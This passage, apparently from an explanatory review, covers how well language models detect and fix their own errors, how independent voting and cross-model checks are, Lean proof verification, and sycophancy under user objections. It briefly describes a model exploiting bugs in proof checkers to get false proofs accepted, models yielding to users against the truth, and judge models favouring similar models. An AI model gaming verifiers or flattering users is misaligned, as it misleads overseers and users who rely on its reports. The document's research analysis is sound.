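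*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the conclusion of a reasoning model's reasoning with the final answer it wrote afterwards. It reports that a wrong conclusion was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9 per cent of problems. That figure is low partly because the reasoning was seldom wrong. When it was wrong, the models recovered in between 0 and 11 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. These figures leave out any errors that the models caught while they were still reasoning.

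Kang and colleagues report a similar figure for two small models they had trained on reasoning written by Qwen3-8B, another small model. When a model's current answer was wrong, its next answer was right only 3.6 to 5.9 per cent of the time.

Agents that operate computers do much better. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), they recovered without help from 55 per cent of errors in desktop tasks (659 of 1,202) and 33 per cent in web tasks (66 of 201). But an agent that clicks the wrong button can often see the consequences on the screen, while a model that forgets to carry a digit gets no such sign unless it checks further.

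These studies don't cover the leading models of late 2026. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not on whether they could find their own mistakes. Six models tried to match three exam answers to the ages of their writers, then explained their choices after learning the correct ages. The least accurate and most confident of the six mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. If a model explains a mistake well after someone else points it out, that is weak evidence that it could have found the mistake itself.

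### Planted errors and real ones

Real errors are hard to collect, so researchers often plant them. Phan and colleagues inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning and let the models continue. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models explicitly corrected the error less than 6 per cent of the time. In 55 to 78 per cent of cases, their reasoning kept the error and reached a wrong conclusion, but they still gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected 43 per cent of the planted errors in those problems and 82 per cent in harder ones.

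*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise finds that models sometimes answer correctly without mentioning an altered step. In those cases, the written reasoning did not determine the answer, so reading it is a poor way to tell what the model detected.

The rate for real errors was much lower, at 0 to 11 per cent. One likely reason is that real errors tend to occur in problems the model finds hard, while planted errors can also occur in easy ones. If a problem is misleading, whatever caused the error is still there when the model rechecks its work.

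In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small models to correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They inserted errors, including forgotten carries, into correct worked solutions and followed each error with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then trained the models to produce those two lines but not the error.

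After the models had learned to recognise planted errors, the researchers tested them on real ones, which the same base models had made after training only on clean solutions. Qwen2.5's recognition rate fell from 94 to 8 per cent on Sudoku, and gemma-3's fell from 83 to 20 per cent on multiplication. Qwen2.5 still recognised 78 per cent of the real multiplication errors but corrected only 40 per cent, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong line.

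The planted errors were realistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues sampled 10,000 artificial errors at each place where a model had gone wrong, and the samples included the model's exact error at least 95 per cent of the time. But the researchers placed their errors at random, while a model's own errors occur in places that depend on the context. A plausible explanation is that whatever makes a model write 326 for 8 times 47 at a particular point also leads it to accept 326 when it rereads the line.

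Kang and colleagues found that training on examples of real corrections didn't help either. They trained two models on sets of solutions, varying the share that included a wrong answer later corrected from none to all. The models became no better at correcting their own wrong answers. Training on solutions with more reflection did raise accuracy, but almost entirely by making the first answer right more often.

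### When something else finds the error

Researchers can use software to find mistakes and see what models gain when they only have to fix them. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) used algebra software to test equations while a model was writing them. When the two sides of an equation had different values, the software discarded anything after that line and added a note that the line was wrong, with the mismatched values. It did not supply the correct line.

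Across 2,700 problems, each attempted five times, accuracy rose from 62.4 to 68.0 per cent for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2 to 48.2 for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4 to 24.8 for Qwen3-4B. Nearly all the improvement came from solutions where the software had flagged something.

The gains were generally larger on problems that a model solved inconsistently. Qwen3-30B improved by more than 8 points on problems it had solved in one, two or three of four other attempts, and these problems accounted for about 82 per cent of its total gain. One would expect this pattern if the software mostly catches slips. It can't detect a misread question or a wrong strategy, because every equation that follows may be correct.

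Language models can fix many errors that they miss on their own, but they often fail even when told where the error is. Theron stopped models just after their first wrong step and added a sentence saying that the step seemed to contain an error. The models then reached the right answer 13 to 43 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 21 per cent without that sentence.

Doubt also does damage when the step was right. In another test, Theron replaced the model's stated confidence with either 95 or 10 per cent, and told it to re-examine its work if the figure was below 50. After a wrong step, the low figure raised Llama's success rate by 15.9 points. After a correct step, it lowered the rate by 22.8 points. The share of doubted steps that must really be wrong for the doubt to do more good than harm is

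loss ÷ (gain + loss) = 22.8 ÷ (15.9 + 22.8) = 59 per cent

The threshold was 81 per cent for Mistral, 28 per cent for Qwen and about 21 per cent for Phi-4, though the Phi-4 figure comes from a small sample. For Llama and Mistral, casting doubt on steps at random would do harm unless most steps were wrong.

### Do stronger models make deeper mistakes?

A better model makes fewer errors, but those that remain might be harder for it to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested this on 500 multi-step arithmetic word problems with three older models. DeepSeek-Chat got 94 per cent right, Claude 3 Haiku 70 per cent and GPT-3.5 66 per cent. When prompted to verify their wrong solutions, DeepSeek repaired 5 of 30 (17 per cent), Haiku 43 of 148 (29 per cent) and GPT-3.5 45 of 168 (27 per cent).

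Li proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the question, while weaker ones make more arithmetic mistakes, which are easy to fix. The idea is reasonable, because if the bookkeeper stopped making slips, only her errors on misleading problems would remain.

The evidence for it is weak. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true repair rate could be anywhere from 6 to 35 per cent, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models. Each model also classified its own errors, and a model that has just got a problem wrong may not classify its mistake reliably. Even if the classifications are accurate, they don't fit very well. Arithmetic mistakes made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors and only 37 per cent of Haiku's, yet Haiku repaired slightly more.

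Kang and colleagues report first and final accuracies, which allow another test. Dividing the rise in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong gives the net share of wrong answers that the model corrected, after subtracting any right answers it changed to wrong ones.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
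| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |

Here the stronger models mostly repaired a larger share of their errors. This doesn't refute Li's finding, because these models reflected without being prompted to and worked on harder problems. Difficulty may matter a good deal, as it did in Hägele and colleagues' tests, where it affected how consistently the Qwen3 models erred. For now, we can't safely assume either that a stronger model will find its own mistakes or that it can't.

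Li's results show that models that notice more of their mistakes don't always repair more. When asked whether their own wrong solutions were correct, GPT-3.5 rejected 82 per cent, DeepSeek 57 per cent and Haiku only 10 per cent, although Haiku repaired the most. Haiku may have solved some problems again without identifying what was wrong. GPT-3.5's 82 per cent is hard to interpret because Li didn't ask about correct solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent.

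### Whose mistake does it seem to be?

Models may be more likely to point out an error if it seems to be someone else's. Chat software labels each piece of text in a model's context as coming from the user, a tool, the system or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) changed the label on a false statement without changing its wording.

Researchers planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among a model's own thoughts and kept 30 problems on which the model continued without correcting it. Then they asked the model to check its reasoning. In some versions, the same statement also appeared as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the system's memory.

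Llama-3.3-70B never openly rejected the statement in the mathematics problems when it appeared only in the model's own thoughts, but did so 87 per cent of the time when it also appeared as a memory entry. The rate rose from 17 to 70 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B and from 53 to 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Across nine models and three types of problem, at least one outside label made a statistically significant difference in 10 of 12 combinations.

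Chen and colleagues found that repeating the statement within the model's own thoughts raised the rate by only 7 points, so seeing it twice was not the main reason. Marking it off with brackets or tags, without attributing it to a new author, raised Qwen's rate to between 33 and 40 per cent. Part of the effect therefore came from making the statement stand out.

The labels had much less effect on whether the final answer was right. Chen and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy, although with 30 problems per comparison they could have missed a moderate one. Models often recalculated the correct result without mentioning the false statement, much as the DeepSeek models did with planted sums. A model that doesn't flag an error may therefore still have checked the calculation correctly.

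They argue that models learn in training to respond to what users and tools tell them, and get little practice at rejecting their own thoughts. This explanation fits ordinary chat models better than reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the planted statement every time, whatever its label, and gpt-oss-20b did so 77 per cent of the time even without a new label. Because the statements were planted, the experiment shows how models treat errors that look like their own, which may be easier to catch than errors they really made.

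In another test, the label did seem to affect final answers. On mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved, it adopted a falsehood planted in its own thoughts about 83 per cent of the time, but at most 3.3 per cent of the time when the falsehood came from outside. But when the researchers told Qwen to treat its memory as true and not to verify it, it adopted 70 per cent of the false entries.

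## How independent are fresh runs, other methods and other models?

A fresh run can't copy the earlier answer, because the model doesn't have it. Fresh runs are easy to make, so developers often ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022) introduced this method as *self-consistency*. Many people call it majority voting, though the winning answer only needs more votes than any other.

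Wang and colleagues prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled a varied set of solutions, and kept the most common final answer. Voting can overcome a mistake in the model's most probable solution when several less probable ones reach the right answer by different routes. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on grade-school word problems.

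### What a vote converges on

As the number of samples grows, a vote is more likely to pick the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gets a question right 30 per cent of the time. If it gives each of 14 wrong answers 5 per cent of the time, a large vote will almost certainly be right. But if it gives one wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, a large vote will almost certainly be wrong, and a single run would be better because it has a 30 per cent chance of being right.

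Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting does harm on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models without reasoning training answered each question 64 times. Compared with a single run, voting made a right answer less likely on 57 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama.

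Voting over many runs can raise a model's overall accuracy while removing its chance of being right on most questions. Suppose that on six questions in ten, a model has a 20 per cent chance of being right and gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, while on the other four it has a 55 per cent chance of being right. A single run gets 34 per cent right on average. A vote over a very large number of runs gets all of the four right and none of the six, so accuracy rises to 40 per cent.

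### How well does agreement predict correctness?

With Bahuguna's two models, a user who couldn't see the right answers would have had trouble telling good votes from bad by how strongly the samples agreed. In the group of questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5 per cent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 per cent for Llama, when guessing would give 25 per cent. Llama's figure is imprecise because few questions reached that level of agreement. Bahuguna also tried accepting the most common of eight answers if at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise voting with all 64. This reduced sampling by about a third but made the answers no more accurate.

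A larger model, GPT-4.1, had similar trouble. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 per cent of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80 per cent of its samples agreed. Ding's data came from students on a graduate course, and nobody recorded which version of the model they used.

Newer models get far more of these questions right, but repetition may not expose the errors that remain. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error *self-consistent* if a model gives the same wrong answer in 15 further samples. They tested Qwen and Llama models of nine sizes on trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

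Disagreement between samples is still a good warning of errors that vary from run to run. One common detector measures how widely a model's samples differ in meaning. When Llama-3.1-8B's errors on science questions varied, the detector rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 88 per cent of the time. When its errors were consistent across samples, the figure was 46 per cent, slightly worse than chance.

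Reasoning seems to make a model's errors fewer but more alike. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, for both models and on all five sets of problems. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30 to 49 per cent. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37 to 14 per cent on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on those 500 problems voting removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

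In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 questions from recent mathematics contests. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4 per cent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43 per cent of cases, so even perfect selection from the samples would have raised accuracy to only 87.7 per cent. Eight more runs by the same model hardly ever overturned a vote. After a wrong vote, though, usually no answer came up in five or more of the eight runs, so agreement between runs was more informative here than in Bahuguna's tests.

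### How many independent runs are thirty runs worth?

A standard formula turns the correlation between runs into a number of independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), an analysis of a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives it as

effective number of runs = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

where *N* is the number of runs and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. If ρ is 0.3, eight runs are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of runs is worth more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3.

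The correlation can be much higher than that. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough estimates of quantities, the errors of two estimates from the same model correlated at 0.906, compared with 0.591 for estimates from two different models. By the formula, 30 estimates from one model are worth 1.1 independent estimates, and 30 from different models are worth 1.65. Mistakes in the answer key would also make the models' errors correlate, but removing the suspect questions, about one in 18, changed the results only slightly.

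Researchers have tried several ways to make a second run less like the first. No experiment compares them all, so this ranking is partly a judgement. The evidence is weakest for telling the model to use another method or rewording the question, a little better for hiding the earlier answer, and mixed for asking a different model. Running code has better support. Checking a formal proof has the best support, but few questions allow it.

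### Prescribing a method or rewording the question

*Model Capability Dominates* describes an attempt to make votes more independent by giving each run a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards from the answer. The strategies did not help, and using a more capable model mattered much more.

This result is consistent with the bookkeeper's gain from a second method, because her two methods led to errors on partly different problems. A model made to work backwards may still misread the question in the same way, and may be worse at working backwards than at the approach it would have chosen.

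Changing the question can expose some fragile answers. Ding shuffled the order of the options in multiple-choice questions, and the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50 to 29 per cent. Some of the agreement had therefore depended on the order of the options. Shuffling can reveal this, but it can't reveal that the model has learned a false fact about chemistry, because the model will give the same wrong answer in any order. We also can't tell from Ding's result how often an answer that stays the same after shuffling is right.

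### Hiding the earlier answer

Hiding the answer prevents copying, but the votes above still shared many errors even though they all came from fresh runs. Hiding the answer may help more when a model reviews finished work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 artifacts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them under four conditions.

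| What the reviewing model could see | Planted errors found | Complaints that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a new session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| The work and the original instructions, in a new session | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| The whole original session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| The whole original session and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

On a score that combines the two columns, a fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single review there. Song first reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but later excluded one set of single-review results because it could not be verified. In the remaining results, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

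Song's reviewers who saw the original session could see what the user had asked for, and they found slightly more of the errors in how well the work suited its intended setting (18 per cent compared with 13). So hiding the whole session can remove useful information along with the earlier answer. A user who wants a sum checked can avoid this by giving the fresh run the whole question and leaving out only the result.

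In every condition, the reviews missed more than two thirds of the errors planted in existing work. The experiment does not measure how often a model repeats its own mistake when it solves a problem again from the beginning.

### Asking a different model

Different models often make the same mistakes, so another company's model may be a less independent check than its different training suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this in two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In the other, covering 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

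Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree often anyway:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

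Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right on 90 per cent of four-option questions would agree on about 81 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their similarity is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

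They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B did better on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

More recent judges still share errors across companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports tests in which models had to pick the better of two responses. The most advanced models were right 89 per cent of the time on one benchmark, and the errors of those from different companies correlated at 0.42. Because there were only two options, two judges who were both wrong always agreed. If two judges are each right 89 per cent of the time and agree, the probability that they are right is:

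| Correlation between their errors | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% |
| 0.07 | 97.7% |
| 0.42 | 94.0% |

The middle figure, 0.07, is the correlation between the advanced judges and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. A less advanced model can therefore be a more independent check. But it tends to be less accurate, and the most independent panels did not always have the most accurate votes.

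Knowing who developed two models is a poor guide to how independent they are. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model shared more errors with a model from Google's Gemma family than with a smaller Qwen model. A second stage of checking added 10 percentage points of accuracy where its errors overlapped least with the first judge's, and 3 points where they overlapped most, though the paper tested only six arrangements. *Hidden Clones* (2026) did find higher correlations within families (0.67) than between them (0.53) among 17 models that answer questions about images, but the 17 models were still worth fewer than three independent voters.

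*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The 0.77 figure overstates how much faulty reasoning the models share, because forecasters' errors can also match when their reasoning is sound. If several forecasters correctly give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, they all miss by the same amount.

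Tan and colleagues' results are more encouraging. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 per cent of the time. Their test for a shared error is much stricter than Kim and colleagues', which compared one answer from each model and counted only questions that both got wrong. If a second model repeated an error in half of its samples, that error would not count towards the 9.6 per cent, but a single answer from the model would still be a poor check.

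Combining models can also be worse than using the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Ma and Zhang found that a stronger model could correct a weaker one's votes, but that the pair never clearly beat the stronger model alone.

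When a reviewer only accepts or rejects answers, which answers it rejects matters more than how many. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers caught more errors than a reviewer from another model family, but it also rejected 35 per cent of its correct answers. Only 15 per cent of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 43 per cent for the other reviewer, the only one that raised accuracy significantly. Self-review did little damage, mainly because the model kept its answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections.

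### Running code

A model can also write a program to solve the problem and run it on a computer. This avoids arithmetic slips such as a missed carry, and the program can count thousands of cases that a written solution would need a clever argument to handle.

Ma and Zhang compared programs with further reasoning by the same models. They replaced the original vote only if enough of eight new attempts agreed on a different answer. When they required six to agree, programs corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 questions, about one in eight of the wrong votes, and overturned no right ones. Further reasoning corrected very few, and none when they required seven.

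The same model still writes the program, so if it misreads the question, the computer will accurately carry out the wrong calculation. Many programs also failed to produce a usable answer, and the corrections came from a small number of questions. Ma and Zhang did not separate the effect of running the code from the effect of having to approach the problem as a programmer.

### Checking a formal proof

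A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The proof assistant Lean is a program that verifies proofs written in its own language. Mathematicians formalise their work by rewriting it in that language (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). A small core program called the kernel then accepts or rejects the proof. Users can also export proofs and have other programs check them (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026).

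The proof checker's kernel should reject any step that does not follow, even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable or would make the same mistake a thousand times. The check is therefore independent of the model in a way that another answer from the same model, or from a similar one, is not.

But Lean only checks a proof of the statement it is given, which may not be what the mathematician meant. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The example uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would not accept a proof of it.

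A misstatement that is true but too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof. For example, a theorem about all even primes greater than 2 holds trivially because there are none. To rule this out, someone has to read the statement and its definitions, which can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena Project considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is correct. This makes sense if a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false, and therefore unprovable.

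On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that reported progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error in one manuscript invalidated its argument, and with it two other manuscripts that relied on its construction. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did. That alone is weak evidence for Lean, since there was only one original error and most of the manuscripts had no code. The stronger reason to trust Lean is that its kernel should reject an argument that fails because of a wrong sign.

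A paper can also come with Lean code that does not prove its main result. Xena Project found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main claim. Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, the computer used by Xena Project's reviewer ran out of memory, and the reviewer could not confirm anything until Anthropic lent a much larger machine.

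The kernel can have faults too. Lean's *Language Reference* (2026) records a bug, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, including a false one. A separate checker called nanoda did not have that bug. But Ramana Kumar, the researcher who found the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Two checkers with different bugs protect well against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger both bugs. They protect less well against a model that has learned to get proofs accepted by any means, because it can search for the rare proof that both wrongly accept.

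## What should a model conclude when it re-derives its answer after a user objects?

Few answers come with a proof that a computer can check. Suppose a user writes "I don't think that's right" and the model works through the question again in the same conversation and gets the same answer. It now has two new pieces of evidence. The objection counts against the answer, and the matching result may count for it. The model should weigh them separately because each has its own likelihood ratio.

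### The objection and the new result

Suppose a model makes errors at the same rates as the bookkeeper. About 90 per cent of its answers are right, and about half of the wrong ones come from misleading problems, on which it nearly always repeats the same mistake. Users object to 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones. The table starts with 100,000 answers and shows how many remain at each stage.

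| Stage | Right | Wrong on a misleading problem | Wrong through a slip | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first answers | 90,250 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 90% |
| A user objects | 4,513 | 1,500 | 1,425 | 61% |
| A fresh run then gives the same answer | 4,287 | 1,354 | 4 | 76% |
| A further fresh run gives it too | 4,073 | 1,286 | 0 | 76% |
| Instead of fresh runs, a method misled half as often gives it | 4,287 | 679 | 4 | 86% |

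Users are six times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, so an objection cuts the odds that the answer is right from about 9 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. If a fresh run gives the same answer, those odds roughly double, because the match rules out almost all the slips and leaves hardly any for another run to rule out. A match from the different method raises the odds further because it also rules out half of the misleading problems, but the answer is still less likely to be right than it was before the user objected.

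If the fresh run had given a different answer, the chance that the first answer was right would have dropped to about 13 per cent, and the chance that the new one was right would have been about 75 per cent.

All of this assumes that neither the objection nor the first answer influenced the new run. If the model would have repeated its answer whether it was right or wrong, the match has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 61 per cent.

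### What different objections are worth

A user who asks "are you sure?" after every answer gives the model no evidence of a mistake, but an objection from an expert who seldom objects without good reason does. The next table applies the same calculation to three kinds of user.

| User | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Chance the answer is right after the objection | After a matching fresh run |
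|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| The user in the example | 30% | 5% | 61% | 76% |
| Careful expert | 90% | 1% | 9% | 17% |

A model seldom knows these rates for the person it is talking to. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) accepts that the quantities are usually unknown but still uses Bayes' rule as the standard. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. The paper counts a model as sycophantic about facts when it moves further towards a user's belief than the user's claim justifies, so a model can move some of the way without being sycophantic.

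When the user proposes a different answer, the model can compare its new result with that answer. Suppose the model first got 3,146 for 47 × 68 and the user says 3,196. If a fresh run without the user's figure in its context also produces 3,196, the agreement strongly supports the user, because on an ordinary problem the model in the example would produce any particular wrong figure only once in 400 runs. If the user's figure was in the context, the agreement may be very weak evidence.

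A model can check a specific reason, such as "you forgot to carry the 5", without knowing how reliable the user is. It should look at that line before it redoes the whole sum. A missing carry confirms that the line is wrong. If the carry is there, the objection is much weaker evidence of a mistake, though the user may still be right that the total is wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "unsupported yielding", in which a model drops a right answer when the user has supplied no new information, and "rational updating", in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Training that discourages unsupported yielding may also impair rational updating.

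Models respond very differently to different kinds of objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed short conversations with eleven commercial models about 760,000 times. Each replay contained a question, the model's answer and one line from the user, which the control replays omitted. On moral questions, a user who was fairly confident of the opposite verdict made GPT-5 mini change its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control, while a mild challenge that offered no opposing verdict added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, the ranking by response to opposing opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking by response to challenges alone, so a model that rarely changes its answer when asked "are you sure?" may still change it when told "I think it's B".

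### How a challenge contaminates the new run

A model that re-derives its answer in the same conversation has both its first answer and the objection in its context, so the new derivation may be biased towards either one.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured both effects in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. Then they told it the answer and accuracy of another model, which was fictitious so that they could choose both. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its own first answer, and in the other half "xx" appeared in its place.

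Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 per cent of the time when it could not. When its first answer was visible and the other model's answer was blank, it never changed its answer. Seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave it no new information.

Gemma also gave criticism too much weight. When there are only two options, a reasoner should switch to an adviser's answer only if the adviser is more likely to be right, so anyone whose confidence is above 0.7 should keep their answer when an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it still switched about half the time at a confidence of 0.96. On average, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while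 supporting advice changed it by about the right amount. When Gemma could see its first answer, its final confidence was closer to the ideal, but only because the two biases partly offset each other.

Defending the first answer makes a matching result less informative, and giving way to the user does the same to a changed answer. Suppose the model in the worked example defends its first answer half of the time and otherwise re-derives it properly. A matching result then raises the probability that the first answer was right from 61 to only 67 per cent, instead of 76. If the model instead gives way to the user 30 per cent of the time, whether or not its first answer was right, and otherwise re-derives properly, a changed answer lowers that probability to only 43 per cent, instead of 13. A user who talks such a model out of its answer therefore has much weaker evidence that the answer was wrong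 than if the model had always re-derived it properly.

Models also tend to have more confidence in an answer because it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that they assigned up to 26 per cent more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

A wrong answer in the conversation can lower a model's accuracy even when the model has also been given the right one. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected questions that four open-weight models had answered wrongly from memory. They gave each model passages that contained the right answer, sometimes along with its own earlier error. When the error appeared as a confident earlier reply, Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73 to 57 per cent, though the other three models lost two points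 or less. When a user insisted on the same wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40 per cent, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 95 to 82. When gpt-oss lost a right answer, it declined to answer (34 cases) more often than it adopted the user's error (19 cases).

Those models answered without searching for evidence, but in a separate test two of them searched a collection of documents after a more hesitant hint, which presented the earlier answer as only a "best guess". The share of answers that repeated the wrong guess rose from 2 to 10 per cent for Qwen3.5 and from 3 to 21 per cent for Nemotron.

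### Can a model set the objection aside?

Telling a model to ignore an objection doesn't remove it from the conversation. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a user pressed seven small and medium-sized models to accept a wrong answer. Shnaidman then tried several ways of undoing the effect and checked whether the models' answers and confidence returned to what they were without the pressure. Testing each model on two sets of questions gave 14 comparisons.

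| Attempted remedy | Comparisons in which the model fully recovered |
|---|---|
| The user takes back the claim | 2 of 14 |
| The model verifies its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| The model starts again without the conversation | 14 of 14 |

The test was strict, so some of the models that failed it had partly recovered. The conversation also contained the models' own replies to the pressure, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the user's claims. Either way, someone who wants an uninfluenced result can use a fresh run that leaves out both the replies and the objection.

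Discarding earlier reasoning can help a model abandon a wrong answer without necessarily leading it to the right one, and it can also introduce new errors. *AhaPro* (2026) tested two recent Qwen models on picture puzzles at points where their reasoning had gone wrong. With the earlier reasoning removed, the models stuck with their wrong candidate 32 and 39 percentage points less often, but they found the right answer only slightly more often. Removing the reasoning also introduced errors in puzzles they had been solving correctly.

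Unrelated text can weaken a recheck too. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took reasoning that two models had written after a long irrelevant input and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." The extra checking helped even with the irrelevant text still there, but it helped more when that text was removed.

### When to stop re-deriving

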